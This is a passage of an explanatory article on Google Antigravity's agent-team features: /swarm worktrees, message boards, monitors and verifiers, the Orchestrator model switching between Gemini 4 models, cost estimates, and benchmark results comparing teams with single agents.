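Workers can share one working folder, or each can have its own worktree. A shared folder is enough when the workers only read, or when each edits files that no other worker touches. It needs no setup, every change is immediately visible to the whole team, and there is nothing to merge.

Workers can interfere with each other even when they edit separate files. Suppose the reports package calls a function in accounts, and the accounts worker is halfway through rewriting that function. The reports tests now fail, although nothing is wrong with reports. The reports worker may waste time looking for the bug, or "fix" accounts and make things worse. If it had its own worktree, it would keep a stable copy of accounts until the new version was ready. So worktrees make sense whenever edits might overlap or one worker's tests run another worker's code. Google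 describes /swarm as a tool for "multi-worktree" engineering, which suggests that it expects most big jobs to call for worktrees.

Even six unrelated packages usually share a file or two, such as the list of outside libraries the project uses. In the shop, all six workers would try to add the new date library to that list. The easiest solution is for the coordinator to add it before starting any workers.

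*claude agent teams explained*, a guide from the software company Builder.io to the Claude Code feature, rules out teams for edits to the same file, with "merge conflicts guaranteed, no exceptions". That claim is too strong if the workers have worktrees, since Git can merge changes to different parts of one file. But giving each file to only one agent is still a good rule for splitting a job. The guide allows teams for changes that run through many files, as long as the user can guarantee that no two agents need the same one.

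Worktrees also create extra work. Git copies only the files it tracks, which usually don't include downloaded libraries or private settings, so each worker may have to install the project again before it can run a test. Someone has to clean up the worktrees afterwards, too. In *Antigravity Worktree Feature Issues*, a thread on Google's forum, a solo developer complains that Antigravity put worktrees in folders that weren't obvious and didn't merge or delete them. The developer now types "Sync my local main branch and clean up merged worktrees" to get rid of them. The complaint is about ordinary conversations, which create one worktree at a time. If a swarm also leaves its worktrees behind, six could pile up in an afternoon.

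The same developer mentions working directly on a live database. A worktree doesn't protect the database, because it separates only files. Six workers in six worktrees can still connect to one database and overwrite each other's test data, or customers' real data. Anyone who runs a swarm on such a project should first set up a test database, ideally one for each worker.

Users can also miss the worktrees because of the app's layout setting. Copes explains that the Software Engineering layout shows worktrees, code changes and terminals, while the Knowledge Work layout hides Git altogether. Both layouts run the same agent.

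### The message board

Members of a swarm post on the board with @name to reach one member, @group to reach several, or @all to reach everyone.

In the shop, the accounts worker might discover that the new library rejects a time without a time zone, where the old one assumed UTC. The other five workers will soon hit the same problem, so the accounts worker should post the finding to @all. A question about how refunds record their dates concerns only the payments worker. When the email package is ready for checking, its worker can post to the verifiers as a group without knowing which one is free.

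The addresses probably also reduce how much each member has to read. In the earlier example of a board that everybody reads, fifty agents that each posted twenty messages of 200 tokens added 200,000 tokens to every context. If each message went to just one member, the average member would receive twenty messages, or 4,000 tokens, whatever the size of the team. This reduction depends on the harness adding a post only to the contexts of the members it names. If Google uses the addresses only to decide whom to wake, and those members then read the whole board, most of the reduction is lost.

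The advantage of a board over Claude Code's direct messages is that posts stay up, so the sender doesn't have to know at the outset everyone who will need them. A worker that starts an hour later can look up what the team decided about time zones, and the coordinator can notice that a post to one worker should have gone to three. The user can also read the board.

But the board only helps if workers post to it, and a worker with a short, narrow context may not detect that a change affects code outside its own files. A briefing can reduce this risk with a rule such as "post to @all before you change any function that other packages call".

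### Sleeping members and the monitor

Members with nothing to do go to sleep. Between model calls, an agent is only a saved conversation, so a sleeping member uses no tokens until the harness calls the model for it again.

If a waiting agent instead kept checking for news, it would waste quota. With a conversation 50,000 tokens long and one check a minute for twenty minutes, the model would process a million tokens only to find that nothing had happened. Most of those tokens would be cached, and therefore cheaper, but they would still count toward the quota.

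Sleep also makes it practical to keep a worker after it has finished. Suppose the payments worker finishes after twenty minutes, and five minutes later a verifier finds that refunds have the wrong date. The verifier can post to the payments worker, which presumably wakes with its conversation intact, including the code it has already read. A new worker would have to read the package from the start. The model does have to process the old conversation again when the worker wakes, and after a long sleep the service may no longer have it in the cache, but this should still take less compute than starting over.

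However, if all the agents can sleep while they wait, they can all end up asleep, waiting for one another. Imagine that the reports worker is waiting for the accounts worker to settle a date format, the accounts worker is waiting for a verifier's approval, and the verifier is waiting for the reports code so that it can test both workers' code together. None of them has made a mistake that it could notice by itself, so they could stay asleep all night, using no tokens and making no progress.

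A swarm therefore has a monitor, which wakes only if the whole team stalls. The harness can easily detect a complete stall without a model by checking whether any agent is running and whether the job is finished. It can then wake the monitor to find out which agent is waiting for which. By contrast, /teamwork-preview's timer also catches individual agents that are stuck.

The swarm's rule uses less compute, but it misses some problems. If one worker hangs while five others are busy, the team as a whole hasn't stalled, so the monitor doesn't activate until the others run out of work. A worker also counts as active while it keeps running the same failing test or repeating the same disagreement with another worker. The coordinator or the user has to catch these cases.

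### Checking and combining the changes

A swarm has about one verifier for every two to four workers. In practice, verifiers that didn't write the code do most of the checking, though Franzen writes that the agents check one another's work.

Google's ratio probably reflects how long checking takes compared with writing. If a worker needs 40 minutes to write a piece and a verifier needs 10 to check it, one verifier can keep up with four workers. If checking takes 20 minutes, it can keep up with only two. Finished work would queue up if there were fewer verifiers, and some verifiers would mostly sleep if there were more. Sleeping verifiers use no tokens, but each has to read about the project before its first check.

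The average doesn't account for timing. Workers that start together on pieces of the same size finish together, so the verifiers may have nothing to do for twenty minutes and then receive six packages at once. Workers can avoid this by handing over each part of a piece as they finish it.

A verifier is more reliable when it has existing tests to check the code against. In the shop, the tests already describe how the packages should behave, so a verifier can run them and get a clear answer. Google's tutorial also reruns the test suites after the subagents' changes to check that existing features still work. For new features, the only tests may be ones the worker has just written, so the verifier has to judge the code by reading it, which is much less reliable. For this reason, /teamwork depends heavily on outside checks. KIberblick reports that Google calls these checks "falsifiers", and that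 they can be test suites, simulators, programs that check mathematical proofs, or hardware counters that measure speed.

The tests also have to run again on the combined code. If the verifiers check each package only in its own worktree, all six can pass and the shop can still fail, as with the chart that was written for minutes but received seconds. The safest method is to merge one package at a time and test after each merge. If the tests first fail after the fourth merge, the problem almost certainly involves the fourth package.

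This works for six workers but not for very large teams, because no coordinator could test after every commit (a saved set of changes) at 1,000 commits per second. Lin, writing about Cursor's swarms, describes the failures that appear at that rate and a separate version control system for agents.

### 135 minutes or 40

The shop job can roughly illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of this process. The example uses invented numbers and treats the six packages as completely independent.

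Suppose each of the six packages takes 20 minutes. One agent does them one after another and then checks everything for 15 minutes, so it needs 6 × 20 + 15 = 135 minutes. In a swarm, the coordinator splits the job in 5 minutes, six workers do the packages at the same time in 20 minutes, and the team checks and merges the work in 15 minutes. The total is 5 + 20 + 15 = 40 minutes, which is 95 minutes less than one agent needs.

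Suppose that each package takes 0.5 million tokens to read, and that the shared background (how the shop is organised, what the new library does) takes another 0.2 million. A single agent reads the background and all six packages once, a total of 3.2 million tokens. In the swarm, six workers and two verifiers each read 0.7 million and the coordinator reads 0.4 million, a total of 6.0 million, or nearly twice as much.

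The additional 2.8 million tokens come from three places:

- The two verifiers account for 1.4 million.
- Five more workers reading the same background account for 1.0 million.
- The coordinator accounts for 0.4 million.

Half of the difference therefore comes from independent checking, which the single agent in this example doesn't get. A fairer comparison would give the single agent a verifier too, which would shrink the gap to about 2.1 million tokens.

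At Carbon's December price, the reading costs about $13 for one agent and $24 for the swarm. The extra $11 is a very good price for saving an hour and a half if a programmer is waiting for the result, but the swarm may be a bad choice for a subscriber who is close to the weekly limit.

These figures count each piece of text once. If they also counted the repeated processing of long conversations, as the earlier comparison of one agent with four workers did, the single agent would look worse, so a swarm doesn't always cost twice as much.

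Adding more workers saves less and less time, because splitting, checking and merging still take 20 minutes. If the six packages could each be split cleanly in half, twelve workers would finish in 5 + 10 + 15 = 30 minutes. That is 10 minutes faster than with six workers, but the extra six would use another 1.2 million tokens to read the background, before counting any extra verifiers.

Small jobs also gain little from a swarm. With six packages that take two minutes each, one agent needs 27 minutes and the swarm needs 22, which is hardly worth the extra quota.

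None of these totals includes the user's own review. If reading the changes takes an hour in either case, the comparison becomes 195 minutes against 100, so the swarm is about twice as fast overall instead of more than three times. Seroter worries that coordinating agent teams may also bring on decision fatigue sooner.

### When the packages depend on each other

The time saving came from the assumption that nobody has to wait. Keep the same six packages at 20 minutes each, but let some of them need the finished version of another before they can start:

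| How the packages depend on each other | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 135 minutes | 5 + 20 + 15 = 40 minutes |
| Five of them need accounts | 135 minutes | 5 + 40 + 15 = 60 minutes |
| They form three pairs, and each pair needs the one before | 135 minutes | 5 + 60 + 15 = 80 minutes |
| Each package needs the one before | 135 minutes | 5 + 120 + 15 = 140 minutes |

In the last row, the swarm is five minutes slower than one agent. The verifiers could check early packages while the workers do later ones, which might bring the time down to 130 minutes or so, but the swarm would still save little or no time. It would also still use more tokens, because each worker has to read the background when its turn comes, although workers use no tokens while they sleep. The user would pay nearly twice as much for the same result in about the same time, though the independent checks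 might be worth something.

The coordinator can sometimes remove a dependency. The reports worker may need only the names of the accounts package's functions and the format of the dates they return, rather than the finished package. If the coordinator settles these details at the start, both workers can then begin at the same time. Suppose this first step takes 15 minutes instead of 5, and merging takes 25 instead of 15 because some of the details are wrong. The swarm would still finish even the last row's job in 60 minutes.

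A risk of this approach is that the reports worker has to test against a stand-in that returns made-up dates until accounts is ready, and the stand-in could be left in the finished code. The migration method in /teamwork avoids this by starting each module only after the ones it depends on are ready, which is slower but safer. For the shop, agreeing on the details first seems fine as long as the final tests use the real packages. For an operating system's core, I'd rather have the agents wait.

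### Which models the members use

The coordinator is the conversation's agent, so it runs on the model the user chose for that conversation. Workers can run on a faster model, as they do in Keverenge's account of the launch.

If the user doesn't mention models, the workers presumably use the coordinator's model. The natural way to change this is to name the models in the prompt, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash for the workers and Carbon for the verifiers. Claude Code users choose models for their teammates this way. It's worth checking early that the workers have started, because some of the first /teamwork-preview users made no progress when Antigravity couldn't find a valid model for their subagents.

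In the shop example, the workers read 4.2 million of the 6.0 million tokens. If they use Flash at $0.75 per million tokens and the coordinator and verifiers stay on Carbon at $4, the reading costs about $10, compared with $24 with every agent on Carbon. A single agent on Carbon costs $13, so a mixed swarm could be faster and cheaper unless Flash's mistakes needed several rounds of corrections.

I'd cut spending on the workers before the verifiers, because a verifier can send back a worker's mistake but nobody routinely checks the verifier. Using a different model for the verifiers should also make them a bit less likely to miss the same things as the workers.

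### What happens when the quota runs out

All members draw on the same subscription quota, so a swarm that uses it up stops mid-task. With /teamwork-preview, the user could then buy credits and tell the team to continue, and /swarm probably works similarly. The monitor is unlikely to help much, because if it needs a model to work out why the team has stalled, it has no quota either.

In a swarm that mixes models, some agents may stop before others, because Antigravity has had limits for particular models, such as the one for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the Pro plan. If the workers' model reaches its limit first, the coordinator and verifiers could keep running for a while with no active workers. The coordinator might then move the workers to another model, which the user might not want if that model costs much more.

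The state of the project depends on where the workers were editing. In a shared folder, the user may be left with six half-converted packages and a shop that doesn't start. With worktrees, the unfinished changes stay in their own folders, and the user's copy still works as before. That is reason enough to use worktrees for a job that might run into a limit, even if the packages share no files.

A user can roughly estimate how many tokens a swarm will use by first giving one package to a single agent. In the shop example, that takes 0.7 million tokens, and the full swarm takes 6.0 million, between eight and nine times as much. If the first package uses 2% of the weekly quota, the swarm would need about 17%. In the terminal version of Antigravity, the /usage command shows model quotas, and Google also lists a /credits command for AI credits.

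### Which command to use

Google's descriptions of its four options overlap, but each is aimed at a different kind of job.

| Option | What Google recommends or describes it for | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents | Side tasks that can run separately and report back, such as auditing the code in each language | Minutes; about 90 seconds in one small demonstration |
| /boost | Race conditions, algorithms, difficult restructuring, and bugs with no obvious cause | Probably minutes, up to an hour or so |
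| /swarm | Massive engineering tasks that parallel teams can divide across worktrees | Probably from half an hour to several hours |
| /teamwork | Very long projects and large migrations with strong automatic checks | Many hours to several days |

The durations for /boost and /swarm are estimates based on the kind of work, not figures from Google. Those for subagents and /teamwork are supported by some examples, including Seroter's ninety-second app and the 12-hour operating system.

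Subagents are the default, since the main agent starts them without a special command. Osmani recommends Claude Code's subagents for focused tasks where only the result matters, and the same advice fits Antigravity's subagents. Helpers don't need a message board if they have no information to share with each other.

/boost is for hard jobs, and /swarm is for big ones. A bug that loses one order in a thousand is hard, even if the fix is tiny. The date library job is big because it takes hundreds of edits, though each one is easy. If a job is both hard and big, it may be best to use /boost on the hard part first and then give the solution to a swarm.

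/swarm and /teamwork are harder to tell apart, because both divide a large project among agents and check the results. /teamwork has more features for running unattended, such as replacement managers and an auditor. These probably matter more than speed on a job that takes several days. /swarm starts from the user's current conversation and has a board that the user can follow, so it suits a job that the user wants finished today and is willing to check on, such as the shop's dates. Rewriting the whole shop in another programming language would suit /teamwork, provided that the old tests are good enough to show whether the new shop works.

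## Orchestrator, Hydrogen and Neon, 12 to 18 November 2026

On 12 November, two days after the public release of /swarm, Google added an option called Orchestrator to the model menu in Antigravity. With Orchestrator selected, a task still has one agent, but the agent's model changes as it works. The first version switches between Carbon, Google's strongest and most expensive model, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster and cheaper one that came out the same day. A second version, which uses Gemini 4 Neon instead of Carbon, followed Neon's release on 18 November.

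### Choosing a model before the work starts

Most programming tasks mix hard steps with easy ones. Working out why a refund has the wrong date may take a lot of thought, while changing the faulty line and rerunning the tests takes very little. Someone who picks Carbon from the menu uses it for both, which wastes time and quota on the easy steps, and a team of agents that all run on Carbon multiplies the waste. Google warned against running parallel agents on a top model for routine work for this reason, and offered Orchestrator as the alternative for everyday features and debugging.

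Google describes the static router as the industry's common solution. This program estimates a task's difficulty from the user's first prompt and gives the whole task to the cheapest model that seems good enough. This works well for a short question, because the prompt contains most of the information the router needs. But an agent may work for an hour and reach the hard part only after forty minutes, when the router has already chosen the model. If the estimate was too low, the cheap model gets stuck, and if it was too high, the expensive model does all the routine edits.

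Static routers are simple and predictable, and they never have to move a task from one model to another. Google had no reason to dwell on these strengths because it was promoting an alternative.

### One bug fix, two models

Orchestrator can switch back and forth between models during a single trajectory (the full sequence of steps an agent takes on one task). According to *Google Antigravity推Orchestrator 實現AI模型動態切換* (葉, 2026), Carbon usually investigates and plans, Hydrogen edits the code and runs the tests, and Carbon takes over again if Hydrogen gets stuck.

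Suppose the online shop from the earlier example is in New York, and its daily report shows some refunds a day late. The fix might go like this:

1. Carbon reads the payments and reports packages. It finds that the shop stores times in UTC, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter, and that the report never converts them back. A refund at 9 p.m. on 3 February is therefore listed under 4 February.
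2. Carbon writes a plan: convert the time in the function that reads refunds, add a test with a late-evening refund, and run all the tests.
3. Hydrogen makes the change and writes the test, which passes. But an old test of the monthly report now fails.
4. Hydrogen tries two corrections. Each one fixes the monthly report and breaks the daily one again.
5. Carbon takes over and reads the failed attempts. It discovers that the monthly report was already subtracting five hours by itself, so the time difference is now subtracted twice. Carbon changes the plan to remove the second subtraction.
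6. Hydrogen makes the change and runs the tests again, and they all pass.

A static router would probably have classified "some refunds are a day late on the report" as an easy bug and left Hydrogen struggling with step 4.

Because all of this happens in one trajectory, Carbon can see what Hydrogen tried. A subagent normally sends back only its final answer, so the agent that receives it may not learn which fixes have already failed. The disadvantage of a single trajectory is that its context fills up on a long job, as it does for any other single agent.

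It is unclear what Orchestrator counts as being stuck. Repeated test failures and repeated edits to the same lines are obvious signals. Mistakes by Hydrogen that no test catches are more worrying. If the shop had had no test for the monthly report, Hydrogen would have finished at step 3 with every test passing, and nothing would have triggered a switch back to Carbon. For code with few tests, it is worth selecting Carbon afterwards and asking it to review the changes.

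### Hydrogen

*Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls the model "our daily driver for agentic workflows". *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) ranks it below Carbon and Argon, as the workhorse for quick, repetitive work such as editing and debugging a repository.

Hydrogen costs developers $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), Google says the model is 2.5 times faster than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cheap model it succeeds. Hydrogen has a context window of about a million tokens and four thinking levels, from low to xhigh, that set how much it reasons before answering.

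Hydrogen's improvement over Flash probably explains why Google released Orchestrator when it did. AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen with 1M-token context and Antigravity Orchestrator* (2026) reports that Hydrogen scored 57% and Flash 18.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of agents on software tasks. If Flash had been the second model, Carbon would have had to come back much more often.

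Hydrogen is much more widely available than Carbon. Free users of the Gemini app can reach it through automatic model selection, and Google rolled it out to Pro and Ultra subscribers. Orchestrator was available only to Ultra subscribers at launch, which is consistent with Ultra being the plan that included Carbon. 葉 writes that Google expected to add more models and plans later.

Hydrogen has since replaced Flash in Antigravity. Google removed Flash and Argon from the model menu on 30 November, according to Ifeng's *谷歌Antigravity转向多模型协作* (2026). The menu now has Neon, Carbon, Hydrogen, Orchestrator and two Claude models. In Ifeng's summary, Google now recommends Neon for everyday programming, Carbon for complex reasoning and verification, and Hydrogen for fast execution.

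### 24% less quota and 19% less time

Google reported that Orchestrator used 24% less quota on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and finished 19% faster. Ifeng reports that the baseline was Carbon working alone and that Orchestrator's success rate was close to Carbon's. Ifeng gives the benchmark's version as 4.0, but 葉, writing the day after the release, gives 4.1, as does AlternativeTo for Hydrogen's score. 葉 compares Orchestrator with "traditional methods", which a reader could easily take to mean a static router.

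Terminal-Bench gives an agent a task in a text terminal and checks the result automatically. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* describes a set of real software engineering tasks, run in real terminal environments, that changes as agents improve. Version 4.0 had 66 tasks, down from 74. According to Terminal-Bench's announcement, the new version dropped tasks that had become too easy and adjusted the time, processing power and memory allowed for each task. As a result, agents ran out of time less often than in 3.0. This matters when comparing speed, because a slow but capable model can fail a task if the time limit is too short.

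These tasks are a reasonable match for the debugging work Orchestrator is meant to do, but they may slightly overstate how well it performs in real use. A benchmark task has a fixed goal and a clear way to tell whether the agent succeeded, whereas a user may change the request halfway through or care about code quality that no test measures.

A set of this size also can't detect small losses in quality. If version 4.1 has about as many tasks as 4.0, each task is worth about 1.5 percentage points. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives Carbon 65.2%, or about 43 of 66 tasks. An agent that solved 41 would still have a success rate close to Carbon's, and it would be hard to tell whether it lost the two tasks through bad luck or because of the switch in models.

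The 19% is also slightly ambiguous. A 100-minute job would take 81 minutes if the time fell by 19%, or 84 if the speed rose by 19%. Either way, the models' own work must have sped up by more than the whole job did, because a program's tests take just as long to run whichever model is used. For example, if tests take up 12 minutes of a 30-minute job, a 19% reduction in the total time saves almost 6 minutes, about a third of the 18 minutes that the models use.

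The choice of baseline limits the result more than any of this. Google introduced Orchestrator as an alternative to static routers and to parallel agents on routine work, but the figures don't compare it with either of these, or with Hydrogen alone. Hydrogen looks like a serious competitor. If versions 4.0 and 4.1 are about equally difficult, Hydrogen solves roughly seven-eighths as many tasks as Carbon at a much lower price.

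### Neon and the second version of Orchestrator

Neon sits between Carbon and Hydrogen. Google announced it on 18 November, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as a model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. It costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost* that Neon cost 50% more than Carbon, the model it was meant to undercut, for its first twelve days. Carbon's introductory price ended on 30 November, and Neon has cost 25% less since. Voss also reports that Neon led Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents with a score of 58.6. On the firm's general intelligence index, Neon scored 61 at its highest thinking level, compared with 54 for Hydrogen.

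In the Neon version of Orchestrator, Neon investigates and plans, and Hydrogen executes. This division suits Neon well because it can be slow to start, taking about 56 seconds to produce its first token at the xhigh thinking level. If a bug fix needed 5 model calls for planning and 60 for edits and tests, using Neon at that level for all 65 would mean waiting about an hour in total for first tokens. Using Neon only for planning would cut that to about 5 minutes, plus the wait for Hydrogen. Lower thinking levels should shorten the delay, so the hour is close to a worst case.

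TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists Neon in Antigravity for both Pro and Ultra subscribers, and Hydrogen is also on both plans. The Neon version is therefore probably the one for Pro subscribers, who had no access to Carbon at launch. Ultra subscribers can use Neon or Carbon as the planner, and they have more reason to choose Carbon for bigger jobs.

### What a $10 task would cost

API prices give a rough idea of how much Orchestrator can save. Suppose a task costs $10 on Carbon alone at December prices, and Orchestrator moves 70% of its tokens to Hydrogen.

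Carbon's remaining 30% costs $3. The other 70% would have cost $7 on Carbon, but Hydrogen costs 37.5% as much per token ($1.50 against $4 for input, $7.50 against $20 for output), so that part costs $2.63. The total is $5.63 instead of $10, a saving of 44%.

The table adds the other combinations, and a second column in which Hydrogen needs half as many tokens again to do the same work.

| Models | Cost | Cost if Hydrogen needs 50% more tokens |
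|---|---|---|
| Carbon alone | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Neon alone | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon 30%, Hydrogen 70% | $5.63 | $6.94 |
| Neon 30%, Hydrogen 70% | $4.88 | $6.19 |
| Hydrogen alone | $3.75 | $5.63 |

In November the same split would have saved much less, reducing the cost of the $10 task only to $8.25. Carbon's introductory price was half its present one, and Hydrogen cost three-quarters as much as Carbon, so even moving every token to Hydrogen would have saved only 25%.

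That makes Google's 24% saving look odd, since it dates from November, when Carbon was still doing part of the work. The most likely explanation is that Antigravity's quota doesn't follow the introductory API prices. If it follows the December prices, moving about 38% of the tokens to Hydrogen would save 24%. Hydrogen may also have needed fewer tokens than Carbon for the same steps.

### Why the real saving may be smaller

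The 44% saving depends on Hydrogen doing its work correctly. If Carbon has to redo half of Hydrogen's share, the user pays for that half twice. The bill then rises by $3.50, to $9.13, which wipes out most of the saving.

The two models may also use different mixes of input and output tokens. Google charges for Hydrogen's and Neon's thinking as output, and presumably does the same for Carbon's. Output costs five times as much as input, and planning involves a lot of thinking. Suppose the $10 task consists of 1 million input tokens and 300,000 output tokens. Carbon still handles only 30% of all the tokens, but its share includes 200,000 of the output tokens. The task then costs $6.73, so moving 70% of the tokens saves only 33%.

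Switching between models can lose the 95% discount on cached input, because one model can't use another's cache. If Orchestrator hands over the full conversation and nothing useful is left in the next model's cache, that model has to process all of it at the full price. For a conversation of 200,000 tokens, that adds about $0.76 when Carbon takes over and $0.29 when Hydrogen does. Four round trips would cost about $4.20, nearly as much as the $4.37 that Orchestrator was supposed to save. In practice, part of the conversation may still be in Carbon's cache when Orchestrator switches back to it, and most tasks shouldn't need four round trips.

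A user can get some of the saving without Orchestrator by trying Hydrogen first and starting again on Carbon if it fails. If Hydrogen fails 43% of the time, as it did on Terminal-Bench, the average cost is $3.75 plus 43% of $10, or $8.05. This saves about 20%, a little less than Google's 24%. Without good tests, though, the user may not notice that Hydrogen has failed, and the failed tasks take longer than they would on Carbon alone. With Orchestrator, Carbon can take over a failing job partway through instead of starting over.

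For subscribers, the saving is in quota. A task that used 10% of the weekly quota on Carbon would use 7.6% if Google's benchmark result held for it, so the user could run thirteen such tasks a week instead of ten.

### How Orchestrator differs from /swarm

Orchestrator changes the model within one trajectory, while /swarm divides a task among several agents, each with its own trajectory. The two are easy to confuse because "orchestrator" ordinarily means someone who directs a group, which is what a swarm's coordinator does.

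A swarm saves time by doing different pieces at once, whereas Orchestrator does the steps in order but does some of them faster. In the date library job from the previous section, one agent took 135 minutes. If Orchestrator cut that by 19%, it would take about 109 minutes. The swarm took 40 minutes when the six packages were independent but 140 when each had to wait for the one before, so Orchestrator would be faster only in the second case. Orchestrator would also use less quota than the single agent, while the swarm used nearly twice as much.

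These numbers are rough because they apply a benchmark average to an invented job, but the direction of the difference is right. A swarm is better if the work divides into independent parts and the user is in a hurry. Orchestrator is the better first choice for a bug, a small feature, or a chain of steps that depend on each other.

A swarm also has verifiers, which start without the reasoning that led to a mistake. When Carbon returns to a task in Orchestrator, it receives the whole trajectory, including its own plan. That helps if Hydrogen carried out a good plan badly, but Carbon may tend to keep repairing a plan that was wrong.

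### Whether a swarm can run on Orchestrator

It is unclear whether a user can select Orchestrator and then start a swarm. The definition of /swarm in Google's documentation doesn't limit the command to a particular model. The coordinator is the agent in the current conversation, so it could in principle run on Orchestrator like any other agent. But Google presents Orchestrator and /swarm as tools for different jobs.

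The combination would have some appeal. A coordinator needs a strong model to divide the job, but much of its later work is routine, such as reading posts and assigning the next piece. A worker could use Hydrogen for most of its edits and switch to Carbon for the one function it can't fix. But every agent that switches models would add its own handover overhead, and if several workers got stuck at the same time, they would all switch to Carbon.

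A simpler way to mix models is to assign one to each role, with Carbon for the coordinator and verifiers and Hydrogen for the workers. In the date library example, the workers read 4.2 million of the swarm's 6.0 million tokens. The swarm's reading would cost $13.50, compared with $24 if every agent ran on Carbon and about $13 for a single agent on Carbon. The earlier version of this example used Flash for the workers and came to about $10, but Flash is no longer in Antigravity's menu, and on 1 January 2027 its API price will double to match Hydrogen's.

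### Assigning models in the SDK

Developers who build their own teams with the Antigravity SDK can choose each agent's model themselves. 葉 describes this as a manual alternative to Orchestrator for multi-agent workflows. A developer might put a planning agent on Carbon, four editing agents on Hydrogen and a reviewer on Neon.

Manual assignment shares a weakness with a static router. If an editing agent on Hydrogen meets a problem it can't solve, it stays on Hydrogen unless the developer has written a rule for that case, such as "after three failed test runs, pass the task to the agent on Carbon". But the developer can change the rule when it works badly.

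Smith (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen Turns Model Choice Into a Routing Decision*, says teams that build and run software should weigh this control over routing against Google's promised savings. With the SDK, a company can specify in advance that any change to payment code must use its strongest model, and can later use the agent's role to look up which model wrote a faulty line.

Before Orchestrator existed, a paying subscriber complained in the Antigravity forum thread *How can I know what model I'm actually using?* that users had no way to tell. The reply was that the menu shows the model that does the main reasoning, while subagents in the background may use other Gemini models. With Orchestrator selected, the menu no longer shows even which model the main agent is using, because that model changes during the task.

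## Do agent teams do better? Results and user reports

Google's most impressive results with agent teams come from /teamwork. Google Research published the latest on 13 November 2026, three days after the release of /swarm. They cover mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine learning, and show that a team can finish some very large jobs. Studies that also ran a single agent on the same tasks have found much smaller benefits.

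### Falsifiers and Rewrite

In /teamwork, several agents try solutions in parallel, and automatic checks, which Google calls falsifiers, determine which solutions work. A falsifier is an ordinary program, such as a test suite or a simulator, so it returns the same result every time, and an agent's arguments can't change that result. A swarm's verifier can run the same programs, but it is a language model, so it may run the wrong check or misread the result.

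"Rewrite" is Google's name for the migration method described earlier, in which the new code must pass the project's original, unchanged tests. In mid-November Google still described it as "soon to be available", so users of /teamwork could not yet run it. KIberblick points out that anyone can copy the main idea by making the test files read-only or having reviewers check changes to them separately. Either approach would work for a swarm too.

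### Zircon, libgav1 and a simulated processor

Zircon is the kernel, or core, of Google's operating system Fuchsia. A quarter of it was already in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many common memory errors. /teamwork, running on Gemini 4 Argon, translated the remaining C++ into about 800,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. According to KIberblick, the new code passes all of the kernel's unit tests and boots on ARM hardware.

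Unit tests check small parts of a program one at a time. Passing all of them is good evidence that the agents translated the individual functions correctly, and booting shows that the functions work together well enough to start a computer. But unit tests rarely catch kernel bugs that appear only under heavy load or when two processors access the same data at once.

The other migration was libgav1, Google's decoder for AV1 video. The agents rewrote it in about 170,000 lines of Rust, and its output matched the original's bit for bit, as required. That requirement didn't cover speed, and the first version was four times slower than the original. Google then gave the agents a speed target and profiling tools, which measure where a program spends its time, and the Rust version ended up 20 to 30% faster than the original.

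Google Research says human experts collaborated on all of this work. KIberblick's account doesn't describe what the experts did on Zircon. They may only have chosen the project and read the result, or they may have planned the migration and stepped in whenever the agents got stuck. Google also didn't say how many tokens either migration used or how much it cost.

Earlier results, from August, used the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google (2026) reported that /teamwork had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture. The proof checker Lean verified the proof of that conjecture. The agents also wrote a simulator of a RISC-V processor from scratch. It can start a small operating system, and its count of clock cycles is within 0.71% of the real hardware's. The agents sped up two open-source libraries, Eigen and ParlayHash, and both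 projects accepted the changes.

These results apply only partly to /swarm. /teamwork is a different command for much longer jobs, and the projects had unusually good automatic checks. Google also didn't report how far a single agent would have got in the same two weeks with the same checks.

One of Google's own findings counts against using /swarm on tightly coupled code, where each change affects the next. While developing /boost, Google reviewed old runs and found that writing and revising such code in sequence worked better than dividing it among parallel agents. This finding agrees with the controlled studies, though KIberblick gives no figures for it.

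### Which tasks gain from a team

The broadest of these studies, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025), compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and never communicated. Another had a lead agent, a third had agents that all talked to each other, and a hybrid had both a lead and messages between members. /swarm is closest to the hybrid.

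Every design had the same tools, prompts and total budget of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than a lone agent. The percentages in the table are changes relative to the single agent's score. For example, the best team scored 63.1% on financial analysis and the single agent scored 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
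| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Common business activities | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks in a text terminal | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in software | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, are short sequences of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

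The two software benchmarks are the closest to what people do in Antigravity, and no team did much better than one agent on either. The evidence is limited, because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each. If single agents solved half of the bug-fixing tasks, a relative loss of 2% across the eight models would be fewer than two tasks out of 160. The 15% loss is harder to dismiss. Bug fixing is also a poor test of /swarm, because the fix is often a few lines in one place, which leaves no work to divide among agents.

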